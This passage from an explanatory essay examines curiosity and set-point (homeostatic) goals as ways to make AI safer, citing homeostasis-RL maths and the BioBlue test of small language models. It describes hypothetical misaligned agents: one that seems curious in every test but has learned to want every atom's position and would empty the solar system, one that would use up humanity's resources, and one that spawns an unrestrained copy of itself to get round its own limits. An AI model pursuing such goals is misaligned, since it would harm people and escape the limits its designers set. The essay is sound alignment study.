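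Patel asked in the interview why an AI would find people more interesting than whatever it could turn them into. Musk replied that many copies of the same robot would be less interesting than humanity. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk and Other Recent Elon Musk Things* (2026), objects that the AI could make the robots different from one another. People would have to be more interesting than every alternative use of the same resources, not just more interesting than rocks. Mowshowitz adds that an AI that wanted to know where humanity was going could find out most easily by making sure humanity went nowhere.

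*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that healthy, free people are not an especially efficient way to discover truths, so an AI that cared about truth above everything else would have better uses for the resources they consume.

The supplement and Alexander also express doubt that anyone could reliably give an AI the right kind of curiosity. In one of Alexander's examples, training rewards an AI for exploring jungles and distant moons, and the AI seems curious in every test, but the goal it has learned is to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it could achieve this most easily by emptying the solar system.

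No experiment has tested these arguments, which are about hypothetical agents. They are strongest against making curiosity an AI's only goal. Alexander thinks understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI that also had other values.

### Drives with set points

Hunger fades as people approach the amount of food they need, and eating much more becomes unpleasant, so they don't usually eat as much as possible. A drive with a set point works the same way, and some researchers think AI systems would be safer if their goals did too.

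*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the mathematics. If d is the distance between an agent's internal state and its set point, the reward for a step is the reduction in that distance:

reward = d(before) − d(after)

Suppose an agent's energy is 5 units below its set point, the level it needs. A meal that leaves it 2 units below gives a reward of 3. A second meal that leaves it 4 units above gives a reward of −2, because its distance from the set point has grown by 2. The paper proves that an agent that maximises its discounted total of these rewards also minimises its discounted total distance from the set point. The set point can also change with circumstances.

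A set point for curiosity would change the pond example. Suppose the agent wants exactly 1 bit per step and dislikes an excess as much as an equal shortfall. When the best pond yields 0.5 bits, visiting it misses the set point by 0.5, while draining the lake misses it by 7. The agent would stay with the ponds even after it had learned all it could from them, since getting 0 bits misses the set point by only 1.

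But the set point limits only how much the agent learns, so the agent may still do damage that teaches it the right amount. If it could learn exactly 1 bit by draining a small pond, it would drain the pond whenever no harmless source came as close to its target. The agent leaves the lake alone only because draining it would yield much more information than the target.

*Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (Pihlakas and Three Laws, 2025) recommends giving an agent several set points at once. An agent with set points for knowledge, energy use and disturbance to its surroundings could not pursue knowledge to an extreme without neglecting the other two. It could rest if all three were close to their targets.

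Critics answer that a moderate agent might create an immoderate one. An agent that wants 100 paperclips but dislikes effort might copy its program without the dislike of effort and have the copy guard the paperclips by any means. Defenders reply that the agent should count the copy's side effects against its own set points. This works only if the agent predicts those effects and its set points cover them.

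An AI system also might not keep to a set point that it appears to understand. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In one task, a model had to keep a number near a target for 100 steps by choosing how much to add. The number also changed randomly by −5 to +3 each step, so the model needed to add about 1 per step on average. The model earned 1 point for each unit it added, but whenever the number was more than 10 away from the target, it lost 10 points per unit of distance.

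In some runs the models succeeded throughout, and in many they behaved sensibly for tens of steps before going wrong. They then sometimes pushed a number far past its target, or pursued one goal and ignored another, although the penalties were visible. When a number was too high, the models needed to add nothing and wait, which they could do when controlling one number but had trouble doing with two.

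Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been repeating their own earlier actions. If so, the failure is more like a habit than a growing appetite. The two models are also much weaker than current ones. They were given the set points only in their instructions, so the experiment does not show how an agent would behave if training had built the set point into its goals.

### Why bored animals and people rarely do anything drastic

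Bored people usually do something mild rather than drastic. On a long train journey, most bored passengers look out of the window, eat something or start a conversation. The experiments on boredom mostly found mild reactions too. Some people gave themselves electric shocks, but when people could play either birdsong or the sound of a screaming pig, boredom mainly led them to play more birdsong.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the experimenters did not offer any drastic options. No ethics committee would approve an experiment that let bored people cause serious destruction. People who chose birdsong over a screaming pig also had not run out of safe sources of novelty, so the result is little evidence of what they would do if they had.

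Everyday life better shows why people rarely run out of new things. They forget, so an old book becomes worth reading again, and other people keep doing new things. In the example's terms, most people live among ponds that recover faster than they can use them up. Even the volunteers who lay in a bare room wearing goggles could sing to entertain themselves, or leave.

Other drives compete with boredom. Fear keeps animals away from many new things, and hungry rats alternate less between the arms of a maze. A bored parent doesn't usually leave a small child alone to look for adventure. Such drives discourage drastic novelty, as the cost of draining the lake does, but they cover a wide range of dangers that nobody had to list in advance.

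An artificial agent would have this protection only if its designers or its training provided it. An agent with a task, a penalty for damage and a tolerance for doing nothing might respond to boredom as mildly as the train passengers do. An agent rewarded only for gaining information would have no fear or affection to restrain it. If it also learned much faster than people do, the world might not change quickly enough to keep it occupied.
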